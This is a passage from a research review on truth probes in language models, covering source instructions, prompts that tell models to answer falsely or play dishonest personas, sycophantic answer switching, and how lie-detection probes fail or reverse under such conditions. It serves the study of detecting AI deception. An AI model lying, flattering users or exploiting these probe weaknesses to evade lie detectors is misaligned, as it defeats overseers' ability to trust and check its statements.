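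The probes generalized to all three tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, and adding worked examples to the prompt generally improved them. They also generalized in Mistral-7B, but listing the possible answers made them worse on the yes-or-no questions. So a direction learned from isolated facts can still separate right from wrong answers when a long passage comes first.

However, Bao and colleagues paired wrong answers with the original passages and didn't alter any passage to make it false. In the science task, the right answer was therefore true both in the world and according to the passage. The test can't show which kind of truth the probes read, because the two always matched, a problem Jayabahu warns about and calls perfect aliasing.

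The summaries come closer to testing passage truth, since a news article can report events that weren't in the model's training data. A summary counts as false if the article doesn't support it. But the false summaries came from a different dataset than the true ones, so a difference in style may have raised the probes' accuracy.

In another test, Bao and colleagues gave models exam questions without passages, preceded by five worked examples. The probes did about as well when three of the examples had wrong answers as when all five were right. This result may still be consistent with the large effect of false sentences on Llama-3-8B's output, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank and wouldn't reveal an equal drop in all of them. The wrong answers were also to other questions, so they didn't contradict the fact being tested.

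### The default reading

None of these studies ran the simple experiment of training a probe on plain facts, freezing it, and applying it after passages that assert the wrong answer, with no instruction about which source to use. There is therefore no published default score for "Paris is in France" after a passage that places Paris in England.

The most direct evidence comes from Llama 2, where probes respond to a mixture of what the model learned, what the text asserts and the presence of any other text. Training the probe on statements with premises gives the text's assertions more weight. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, plain-fact probes work after passages, but those passages were accurate, so the results don't show whether the probes track the passage or the model's own knowledge. In Mistral-Nemo, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, passages change the activations, but the vectors encode which source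 the model was told to use, so they can't show how a truth probe would respond. Much larger models could behave differently, since Bao and colleagues found more consistent truth directions in more capable models.

An experiment on instructions therefore has to measure its own baseline, with the passage but without the instruction. Suppose a probe's margin for the Paris question is 2 without a passage, 0.5 after the false passage, and −0.5 once the prompt also says to answer from the passage. The passage lowers the margin by 1.5, and the instruction lowers it by another 1. Someone who compared only the first and last margins would attribute the whole drop of 2.5 to the instruction.

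## Whether instructions turn the truth direction

If a source instruction changed the direction that represents truth, a probe trained under one instruction would stop separating true from false statements under another. Existing experiments test this idea with other instructions, which ask a model to judge a statement, answer falsely or speak as a dishonest person. Their results depend heavily on where in the prompt the probe is applied and on what its labels mean.

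### Asking whether a statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with the same statements inside a question: "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:". Six of their nine tasks are about cities and include single facts, negated facts, pairs of facts, and counts such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. The other three are equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations. They trained a logistic regression probe on the last token of the prompt at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models.

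In Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's main model, probes trained on bare statements had low cosine similarity to probes trained on the same statements inside a question about whether they were true. The wording of the question mattered much less. Probes trained with "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" pointed in nearly the same direction as those trained with "Is the following correct?".

A low cosine is weak evidence on its own, so the transfer tests matter more. Poulis and colleagues froze the bare-statement probes and applied them to the prompts with the question. On arithmetic, performance fell substantially in the layers where the bare-statement probes begin to work, and the gap narrowed in later layers. Most of the city tasks showed a similar loss. But on single facts, such as the location of Paris, and on negated facts, performance was low in only a few layers and recovered in later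 ones.

Some of the loss on arithmetic may come from timing. When the prompt contains the question, even newly trained probes start to work only in later layers. Before those layers, there is no separation for a frozen probe to detect, so its failure there doesn't show that the truth direction has changed.

The question also improved transfer between tasks. Probes trained on arithmetic were of limited use on facts when given bare statements, but with the question they were almost perfect on single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts. They still failed on the counting tasks, which are hard even for probes trained on them. There, a probe's AUROC falls from about 1 with two cities in the list to about 0.8 with five, and most of the drop comes with the third city. The gain from the question varied between model families. In the Gemma models, it was clearest for probes trained on counting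 and tested on simple facts.

A possible explanation is that the question gives every task the same kind of answer. After "Is the following correct?", "yes" is the right answer for every true statement, whether it concerns cities or arithmetic, so the probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give. The probe can't depend on one particular word, since the direction is similar for prompts that call for "True" and prompts that call for "Yes". But if the model answers correctly, it answers affirmatively exactly when the statement is true, which is the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu warns about.

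### The effect of the final token

The two prompts also differ in where the probe reads. In the bare statement, it reads the full stop after "France". In the question, it reads the colon after "Answer", where the model is about to reply. Poulis and colleagues used control prompts to separate these effects:

| Before the statement | After the statement | Token the probe reads | Cosine with bare-statement probe |
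|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | nothing | full stop of the statement | high |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer." | full stop after "Answer" | low |
| "Is the following correct?" | "Answer:" | colon | low, almost the same as with the full stop |
| "Read the following sentence." | "Answer:" | colon | low in most layers, but higher than with the question |
| "Green table running bright." | "Answer:" | colon | low in most layers, but higher than with the question |

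Adding the word "Answer" changes the direction considerably, even after four meaningless words, while the punctuation mark hardly matters. Without "Answer", the direction stays close to that of the bare statement, even though the question comes first and could affect every activation over the statement. Much of the change therefore seems to come from reading activations where the model is about to answer. The question also contributes, because the cosine is lowest when the prompt contains both the question and "Answer". Neither "Read the following sentence" nor the meaningless words reproduced the better transfer from arithmetic to facts.

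An experiment on source instructions should therefore measure the truth direction both at the end of the statement and where the model answers, since it could change only at the second. The high cosine at the statement's full stop fits that possibility. However, an instruction to rely on a false passage might give a model a reason to treat a false statement as true, which a question about correctness does not.

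These cosines also compare probes that Poulis and colleagues trained separately for each prompt, and retraining can itself create large differences. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, such differences appeared even between system prompts that produced nearly equal rates of deception. Across 12 pairs of these prompts, the AUROCs of retrained probes differed by a median of 0.335, while a frozen probe's AUROCs differed by a median of 0.025 in the ten pairs where both scores were available.

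### Instructions to answer falsely

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under three prompts. The neutral prompt only asks for an assessment. The truthful prompt adds that the model is honest and must assess the statement correctly, while the deceptive prompt tells the model that it is dishonest and must assess the statement incorrectly.

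Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% under the neutral prompt to 10% under the deceptive one, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 98% to 16%. Long and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that all the models they tested readily reverse their answers. Under the deceptive prompt, Llama-3.1-70B still answered correctly 60% of the time, and Mistral-7B 92% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B also complied less often on negated statements, still answering correctly 32% and 44% of the time.

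The researchers then trained probes on these two models' activations just before the answer, with a separate probe for each layer and prompt. The label was the answer that the instruction called for, so "Paris is in France" had the label "True" under the truthful prompt and "False" under the deceptive one.

One type of probe, which allows for the effect of "not", reached similar peak accuracies under all three prompts:

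| Model | Neutral | Truthful | Deceptive | Layers of the peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.6% | 83.6% | 80.4% | 15 to 17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.1% | 86.1% | 87.1% | 24 to 26 |

The Llama probes were close to chance until about layer 8, while Poulis and colleagues' probes for single facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 when applied at the end of a bare statement. The two sets of probes used different statements, but the gap fits the idea that information about truth reaches the answer position in later layers.

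The probes' success doesn't show that stored truth flipped. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for one becomes a probe for the other when its weights change sign:

σ(−wᵀx) = 1 − σ(wᵀx)

A probe that predicts the instructed answer with 80% accuracy therefore also separates true from false statements with 80% accuracy, so the two remain separable under the deceptive prompt. This doesn't show whether they switched sides, because the researchers trained a new probe for each prompt, and the sign could differ from one probe to the next.

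Long and colleagues instead write that one boundary in the middle layers predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts, and conclude that the model preserves the facts and only later switches to the opposite word. But separate probes don't establish that there is one boundary, and a boundary that always predicted the instructed answer would be following that answer. It would put "Paris is in France" on its "True" side under the truthful prompt and on its "False" side under the deceptive one. To show that the truth direction stayed in place, they would have to freeze a probe trained under the truthful prompt and find that it still ranked true statements above false ones under the deceptive prompt.

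### Features that follow the instruction

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express each activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. For each prompt, they averaged the features over a whole dataset, then compared the averages. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages moved apart mainly between layers 10 and 16, and in Gemma the difference peaked around layer 21. The truthful and neutral averages remained close, with cosine similarities above 0.95. The pattern also appeared on a more varied set of claims, where a two-dimensional plot of the activations did not clearly separate true claims from false ones.

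These averages can't show whether truth flipped either. Suppose the activation for a statement is

x = t·d + m

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, d is the truth direction, and m is an offset that depends only on the prompt. In a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements, the average activation is m, because the truth terms cancel. If an instruction replaced d with −d and changed nothing else, every true statement would look as a false one did before, and every false statement would look as a true one did. The average of every feature would stay the same, so the comparison would find no difference between the prompts. What it detects most directly is a change in the offset.

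The individual features support this interpretation. Long and colleagues selected the two features in each layer that changed most between the truthful and deceptive prompts. At layer 16, one was active almost only under truthful prompts, and at layer 32, one was active mainly under deceptive prompts. A feature that switches on or off with the prompt shows which instruction is present, not how the model represents a particular statement, though Long and colleagues describe these features as flipping. Such a feature may even respond to the wording, since only the deceptive prompt contains "dishonest" and "incorrectly". A prompt that included these words but asked for correct answers would help test this.

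Long and colleagues suggest that features in the middle layers suppress truth and those in later layers strengthen the false answer. They didn't test this by changing the features and checking the output. A feature that identifies the instruction could still affect the model's behaviour, as Minder and colleagues showed for a direction that selects the source.

### General and narrow truth directions

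In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues tested frozen probes on a wider range of material. They propose that a model has both general truth directions, which work in many settings, and narrow ones, which work in only a few. They trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these generally worked well on the others.

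To find out whether general and narrow directions coexist, they removed directions one at a time. They trained a probe on all their datasets together, took its direction v with length 1, and subtracted the part of every activation along it:

x′ = x − (v·x)v

Then they trained another probe on what remained and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on a test about concealing insider trading, and the next few directions also worked across datasets. After removing these and other shared directions, they could still find directions that worked well on one dataset but were close to chance on the rest.

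A probe trained in one setting can combine both kinds of direction. If it fails under a new instruction, the instruction may have affected only the narrow direction.

The frozen probes failed in two settings that resemble a source instruction more than a question about correctness does. One involves sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to please a user. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to science and medical questions, then asked again after an invented expert had stated a different answer. They selected the 8.5% of cases where the model switched and paired each with a prompt in which the expert stated the model's original answer and the model kept it.

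The model's answer therefore agrees with the prompt in both members of a pair. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at separating original answers from switched ones. Restricting the data to questions that the model had first answered correctly made little difference. A probe that detected only whether an answer agreed with the prompt would score near 0.5, but a new truth direction could also produce that score.

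The other setting reverses what the user expects. The prompt is "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or false statement. Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because they go against the request. With these labels, a probe that tracked world truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that tracked whether statements followed the request would have an AUROC of 1. The frozen probes again scored about 0.55, equivalent to about 0.45 for world truth, so they barely separated true statements from false ones.

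A probe trained in the reversed setting and tested on the ordinary statements had an AUROC of about 0.28. If the instruction had only moved statements along the old direction, the expected false statements would have taken the place of true ones, and the probe would have learned the old direction and scored close to 1. If the instruction had left the truth representation unchanged, the probe would have learned the old direction backwards and scored close to 0. The actual score is closer to 0, so part of the ordinary truth direction may remain under the instruction.

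This test uses the average activation over the statement, where Poulis and colleagues found little change after a question about correctness. An instruction that makes falsehood the expected response may therefore have a larger effect on these activations than such a question does. But the difference could also come from the statements, which were drawn from a different collection than the probes' training data. Scoring the same statements with and without the dishonest-person prompt would isolate the instruction's effect.

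### Predicting transfer and the effect of later training

The Mahalanobis cosine weights dimensions by how much the data vary along them. Between these datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Poulis and colleagues used the ordinary cosine for their prompts, so it would be useful to also compute the Mahalanobis cosine between bare and instructed probes.

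Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant, also seems to change the relation between truth directions. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four kinds of truth other than ethics and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. (These probes had a stronger penalty on large weights than those in the main test, so the scores aren't directly comparable with 0.55.)

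In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only with the stronger penalty, so it depends partly on how researchers fit the probe. Still, the Llama results and the OLMo results from Schouten and colleagues are reasons to test source instructions directly on chat models.

### The comparison that is missing

There seems to be no published study that applies different source instructions to the same passages and reads a truth probe under each. Such a study would keep the passage "Paris is in England" and the statement "Paris is in France" fixed, and vary only the instruction: answer from the passage, answer from the model's own knowledge, or report what the passage's author believes. A frozen world-truth probe would then score the statement under each instruction. Existing work covers parts of this design:

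| Study | Passage | What the instruction changes | Frozen probe tested across instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | none | whether the model should judge the statement | yes |
| Long and colleagues | none | whether the answer should be correct | no |
| Ying and colleagues | none, but a user states an answer in one dataset | whether the speaker is dishonest | yes |
| Jayabahu | none, but the prompt states a secret bit | how the model should treat a rival | yes |
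| Adarsh and colleagues | agreeing or conflicting | whether the model should support or refute the statement | no |
| Bao and colleagues | original, unaltered passages | nothing | no |

Adarsh and colleagues come closest to testing whether instructions turn the truth direction when a model is given a passage. They found that moving activations along their truth vectors reliably flips the model's output. But those vectors encode the instruction to support or refute a statement, so the flips don't show that the vectors represent truth.

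Poulis and colleagues' controls, which used no passages, make it likely that a source instruction would change a probe at the answer position more than one at the end of the statement. Ying and colleagues' results with the dishonest speaker, also without passages, suggest that a probe over the statement could fail too if the instruction makes a false statement the expected response. An instruction to answer from a false passage does this, because it makes "England" the expected response.

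Even so, reporting what a passage says is different from lying. The deceptive prompts tell the model to say something false, while a passage-only instruction tells it to answer from a document and doesn't have to mention that the document is wrong. The passage also supports the false answer, which a bare instruction to lie doesn't. A model might represent the two situations differently even when it gives the same answer.

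These studies provide even less evidence about telling a model to answer from its own knowledge, because none of them tests an instruction to set aside a passage the model has just read. If a false passage has lowered a probe's score for "Paris is in France", it isn't known whether telling the model to use its own knowledge would raise that score again or only restore the answer "France".

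## Whether probes follow the instructed answer

For ordinary questions, the true answer, the answer the model is supposed to give and the answer it is most likely to give are usually the same, so a probe trained on such questions could be detecting any of the three. To find out which, researchers create situations that call for a false answer and check whether the probe scores the true or the false answer higher. The first results suggested that probes still favor the true answer. Later results show that many probes favor the instructed answer instead, and that a probe trained to favor the true answer under one instruction can still fail in other situations.

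### Early tests

In 2022, Burns and colleagues placed seven other questions with absurd answers before each test question. In one, the answer was that the 1992 Olympics were held on the moon. They hoped the model would imitate the false answers while its knowledge stayed the same. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search, their method for finding a truth direction without labels, rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

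This fits the idea that a prompt can change a model's answers without changing its knowledge, but it is weak evidence about instructions because nothing in the prompt told the model to answer wrongly. The accuracy of the other five models changed by at most about three points. Correct answers in the added text had a similar effect to absurd ones, so the drop may have happened because the text was odd rather than because it was false.

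The scoring also couldn't have revealed a reversal, because Burns and colleagues counted whichever end of the direction did better on each test set as "true". A probe that was right 16.2% of the time would have counted as 83.8%. (A complete reversal is unlikely here, since UnifiedQA still answered most questions correctly.)

The result also depended on whether the probe used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the prompt, or its decoder, which writes the answer. The 83.8% comes from the encoder. With decoder activations, the probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the model's answers. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) reports that methods of this kind can detect other prominent features of a prompt, such as an inserted character's opinion, instead of knowledge.

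A disagreement between a probe and a model's answer does not by itself show that the model represents the correct answer internally but gives a different one. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were always more accurate than the answers, by between 0.7 and 20.6 percentage points. But in most disagreements, either the probe or the model had low confidence. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on two of the three sets.

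The probes also had the advantage of training examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, the model beat the probe on two of the three datasets. None of their prompts called for a false answer, but training examples could give probes the same advantage on prompts that do.

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) explicitly instructed Llama-2-70B-chat to lie. With the prompts that worked best, it labelled fewer than 5% of simple statements correctly. They trained a probe on each attention head under an honest prompt, then tested the same probes under a lying prompt without retraining them. Long and colleagues did not run this test.

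In the early and middle layers, some of these frozen probes were still right about 90% of the time. After about layer 23, many fell as low as 10%, which means their predictions had reversed. When the researchers copied the outputs of 46 attention heads in layers 19 to 23 from an honest run into a lying run, the model's accuracy on scientific facts rose from 4.4% to 83.0%. They suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the result. If so, whether this kind of probe follows the truth or the instruction will depend on the layer it reads.

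### Opposite day

A similar reversal appears when the probe reads an answer already in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, filled in each answer in turn, and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained a logistic regression probe on general questions, mostly basic science, with no other text in the prompt.

The "opposite day" exchange consists of a request and two examples. In one example, the model says that all Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica. The exchange cut the model's accuracy on general questions from 99.0% to 11.8%. This probe's scores separated true from false answers much less clearly after the request, and they reversed after the examples.

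It isn't clear how much effect the request would have without the examples. In the scripted reply to it, the model denies that it is opposite day and declines to give opposite answers, so the examples may have been needed to make clear what the user wanted.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on every general question, both with and without the opposite-day text, and always labelled the answers by their truth. They did this to avoid a probe that only follows the expected answer. The new direction separated true from false answers both with and without the text.

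### Conversations that reverse the better probe

Although this probe resisted instructions, it still reversed in long conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed two of them to Gemma as if it had taken part. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After each conversation, the probe scored false answers higher than true ones on questions about the conversation's topic, but it still scored true answers higher on general questions.

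The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage it got right:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

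The chakras results are easier to interpret than the results for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), where the right answer is open to dispute. Probes trained without the opposite-day prompts gave similar results after both conversations. So training on those prompts removed one weakness without affecting whatever causes this reversal.

The scores reversed again when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma reply for itself, so it made little difference that another model had written the original replies. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin quickly swung back and forth as the speaker changed. After the chakras conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies moved the margin part of the way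 back. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations change with the role the model is playing, and not that its knowledge has changed.

Openly fictional text had much less effect than the conversations did. The scores hardly changed after a story about a civilization inside the sun, which the model had supposedly written at the user's request. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model also named Gemma.

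The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed reversals similar to those in the 27B version, but weaker. The 4B version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of earlier text. In Qwen3 14B, the opposite-day prompt also reversed the scores. The researchers couldn't test the conversations on this model because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly to begin with.

Contrast-consistent search did worse than the probes trained with labels. With no earlier text, 70 of 100 runs found a direction that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly. After a long conversation, these directions often scored below chance on the topic questions, and often even on general facts. The long conversation is a much harder test than the absurd answers Burns and colleagues used, and the results undermine the hope that a direction found without labels would be less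 affected by the prompt.

### True and false answers under the same persona

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested a wider range of probes on answers that models had written themselves. They gave three models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict known facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. The system prompts were short, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and didn't state the persona's beliefs about the questions. Each model answered 1,486 questions once as a persona, falsely, and once as a helpful assistant, correctly. That makes 8,916 responses.

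In this form, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe that detected only the persona would appear to detect lies perfectly. The researchers prevented this by placing both answers after the same persona prompt. The probe then has to score the assistant's correct answer above the persona's false one, even though the model would normally give the false one after that prompt.

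They evaluated eight earlier probes and also adapted one of them to chat. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The last three columns are separate tests.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in chat, plus instructed wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
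| Plain factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
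| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Most of the earlier probes score well when each answer follows its own prompt, but several score lower under the shared persona prompt. The probe that uses the follow-up question "Did you lie?" after each answer falls from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranks false answers as more honest than true ones.

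The probe's performance seems to depend on whether the true answer is the one the prompt calls for. Moving an answer to a prompt that didn't produce it might confuse any probe, but that isn't the main cause of the failure. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the assistant prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.991, even though the persona's false answer had been moved.

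### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

The last three columns come from tests that each put truth in conflict with one other property. A probe can learn these confounds instead of truth because they usually occur together with truth in training data.

For likelihood, the model takes a quiz that awards a point for each false answer. After 16 rounds of mostly false answers, the false answer is always the more likely continuation. For persona belief, the system prompt describes a character called Nora who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but the model is free to answer either way. For compliance, the prompt asks for the answer to a sum in a certain kind of bracket, and only the wrong answer uses it. When the prompt asks for square brackets, for example, the correct answer is written "(13)" and the wrong one "[11]".

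The nine earlier probes did worst on the compliance test. Eight scored below 0.4, and six of those scored below 0.15. The ninth scored 0.956, but it scored 0 on persona belief and 0.196 on the ordinary persona data, so its high compliance score is only weak evidence in its favour.

These results don't establish that compliance explains all the failures under personas. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt had the worst compliance score, 0.032, but still reached 0.901 with the shared persona prompt. Choosing brackets is also a much smaller change in behavior than acting as a flat-earther. The tests show which properties can make a probe stop tracking the truth, but not how much each one contributes to a given failure.

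Another weakness of the likelihood test is that each round of the quiz states the correct answer before asking for a reply. A probe could pass by checking the reply against that statement, without drawing on what the model learned in training. For questions about passages, we need to know which of these two sources the probe relies on.

### A probe trained on instructed wrong answers

The new probe in the first row is trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. A third of its training examples are plain statements, a third are negated statements, and the rest are questions with an instruction that forces a wrong answer. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers fill in both "Yes" and "No", and label "Yes" as the true answer. The model gives "No" more than 99% of the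 probability it assigns to the two answers, so the true answer in these examples is neither the instructed one nor the more likely one.

Its perfect scores on the three separate tests are therefore not very surprising, as von Klinski and colleagues point out. The score of 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is more informative, because the training data contained no personas.

Part of this improvement comes from changing which token the probe reads. The original probe for plain statements reads the last token of the statement, and its AUROC under the shared persona prompt was 0.607. Reading the marker that ends the model's turn instead raised this to 0.898. Putting the statements in chat format changed little (0.885). Adding the instructed wrong answers on the same topics then raised the AUROC to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1. The instructed wrong answers seem to matter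 more on Gemma 4 31B, where the chat version of the older probe scored 0.215 under the shared persona prompt and the new probe scored 0.988.

The new probe was weaker on fictional characters. On Gemma 3 27B, it averaged 0.900 under the shared prompt but reached only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The researchers suggest that models may mix facts about well-documented fictional worlds with facts about the real one.

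The wording of the answers may also have helped. Every true answer came from a model acting as an assistant, and every false one from a model playing a character. Asked whether the moon landing was staged, the assistant cites expert consensus, while the conspiracy theorist starts with "It's obvious that". Using the same system prompt for both doesn't remove such differences. Lampinen and colleagues avoided them by using only "Yes" and "No" as answers.

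### A durable truth signal or fewer confounds

One way to interpret these results is that models keep a record of world truth that no instruction changes, and that badly trained probes miss it. Alternatively, the better training may only remove the confounds that the researchers thought of, and leave the probe dependent on others. A small extension of the toy model shows why good scores so far can't settle this. Let a probe's score for an answer be

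score = αt + βe + γr

As before, t is world truth, while e is whether the answer is the expected one and r is whether it fits what the surrounding text treats as true. Each is +1 or −1. The weights α, β and γ depend on how the probe was trained.

With ordinary questions, t, e and r are all equal, so the score is (α + β + γ)t and training on these questions can't separate their weights. An instruction to answer wrongly makes e = −t. It doesn't present any false claim as true, so r still equals t, and the score is (α − β + γ)t. Training on both kinds of prompt favours β = 0 but doesn't determine the balance between α and γ. For example, a probe with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.7 classifies every training example correctly.

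After a role-play conversation, a question on its topic has e = −t and r = −t. The same probe now returns (0.3 − 0.7)t = −0.4t and ranks the answers backwards. On general facts, which the conversation did not affect, it still returns t. Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern. But a probe with α = 1 would also show it if the conversation had changed the model's own representation of the topic and so reversed the sign of t.

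Experiments with personas give some evidence for a durable truth signal. In these experiments, too, e and r both conflict with truth, yet a probe trained on elementary facts was mostly correct in three models. Sturgeon and colleagues also found, using a fixed probe, that persona prompts changed the probe's truth scores much less than they changed the models' answers.

Other results support the more cautious interpretation. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three separate tests with AUROCs of at least 0.99, yet scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. Something other than likelihood, persona belief and compliance must have caused this failure, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confounds remain.

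Both groups used Gemma 3 27B, so the choice of model doesn't explain why one resistant probe held up and the other reversed. But the persona prompts were a single line and the model answered one question, while in the conversations, the false claims had built up over several turns and the model appeared to have made them itself. The probes also differed in training data and in the token they read. Running the newer probe on the chakras conversation would help, but neither paper does this.

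A fair test needs a conflict that the probe's designers didn't train for. If there is a durable signal, probes trained against different confounds should increasingly agree and keep working when a new confound appears. If researchers are only removing known confounds, each new conflict should break some probes that passed all the earlier tests.

Even a durable signal might not be the one that drives the answer. Jayabahu compared two directions in a model that had followed a prompt to deceive rivals about a secret bit. A probe trained on both allies and rivals read the bit better. But pushing activations along its direction moved the rate of truthful answers, in cases where the bit was 1, only between 0.365 and 0.524. Pushing along the direction of a probe trained on allies alone moved it between 0.161 and 0.929. The better reading of truth had the weaker effect on behaviour, at least in the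 layer shown. (The push was the same on every trial, so it may have favoured one answer rather than changed how the model used the bit.)

### What this predicts for "answer from the passage"

When a model is told to answer from a false passage, the answer that follows the instruction is false in the world. If the model obeys, that answer is also its more likely output. A probe that tracks either compliance or likelihood will therefore score the passage's answer, "England", above the true one, whatever the model represents as true.

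The formula gives a more exact prediction if r now stands for passage truth. After a conflict passage, r = −t under every instruction, and only e changes with the source that the user names:

answer from the passage: (α − β − γ)t

answer from own knowledge: (α + β − γ)t

The scores under the two instructions differ by 2βt. An ordinary probe with α = 0.4, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 returns −0.2t under the first instruction and 0.6t under the second. This change of sign would make it seem that the instruction had reversed the model's representation of truth, although t is the same in both cases. A probe trained on instructed wrong answers has a β near 0, so it should give about the same score under both instructions. If γ is larger than α, that score will have the opposite sign from t both times, because of the passage rather than the instruction.

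If a resistant probe's output still changes with the instruction, it is more plausible that the representation itself has changed. But training a probe on instructed wrong answers doesn't make it reliable on passages, because those examples don't separate what is true in the world from what is true according to a passage. The probe's training data, or at least its tests, also need to include passages that contradict world knowledge.

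A model's activations may also carry less information about what is true in the world when it answers from a passage than when it is told to lie. Campbell and colleagues point out that a model has to work out the right answer to a true-or-false question before it can consistently give the wrong one. When it answers from a passage, it only has to find the answer, such as "England", in the text. A probe that works perfectly under "always give the wrong answer" may therefore be detecting a truth value that the model computed because the task required it.

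The role-play results are a better guide, because answering as a flat-earther doesn't require the truth either, but they suggest different outcomes. A conflict passage asserts the false claim outright, as the chakras conversation does, but the model hasn't made the claim itself, as in the stories. A reasonable guess is that a resistant probe would still score "France" higher after many passages, though by a smaller margin than usual, and would do worst after long, insistent ones.

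The ordinary probe's reversal should also depend on whether the model obeys, since an instruction the model doesn't carry out may leave the probe's ranking unchanged. Two of Jayabahu's models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In these models, probes trained only on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit, even though the prescribed answer for rivals was always its opposite. In the models that reliably deceived rivals, such probes ranked the answers almost exactly backwards.

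Disobedience is useful for another reason, because it separates compliance from likelihood:

| Instruction | Model's answer | World truth favours | Compliance favours | Likelihood favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the passage | England | France | England | England |
| Answer from the passage | France | France | England | France |
| Answer from own knowledge | France | France | France | France |
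| Answer from own knowledge | England | France | France | England |

A probe that scores "England" higher in the second row is probably tracking the instruction. One that does so only in the first and last rows is tracking the answer that the model is about to give. "England" is true according to the passage in all four rows, so a probe that tracks passage truth would score it higher in every row. Examples for the last row are easy to find because some models still give the passage's answer to most questions when told to use their own knowledge.

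## Passages presented as an opinion, a role or a story

A user can also ask for an answer from a passage by presenting the passage as something a person said and asking what that person thinks. The model should still answer "England", but this answer is no longer false, because it correctly reports the person's opinion. That could matter for truth probes, since a model can report a false opinion without representing that opinion as true.

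### Asking for a narrator's opinion

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, introduced this method as opinion-based prompting. Their template attributes the passage to a narrator called Bob:

Bob said, "{passage}" Q: {question} in Bob's opinion? A:

They reasoned that people can often answer a factual question from memory, but have to read what Bob said to know what he thinks.

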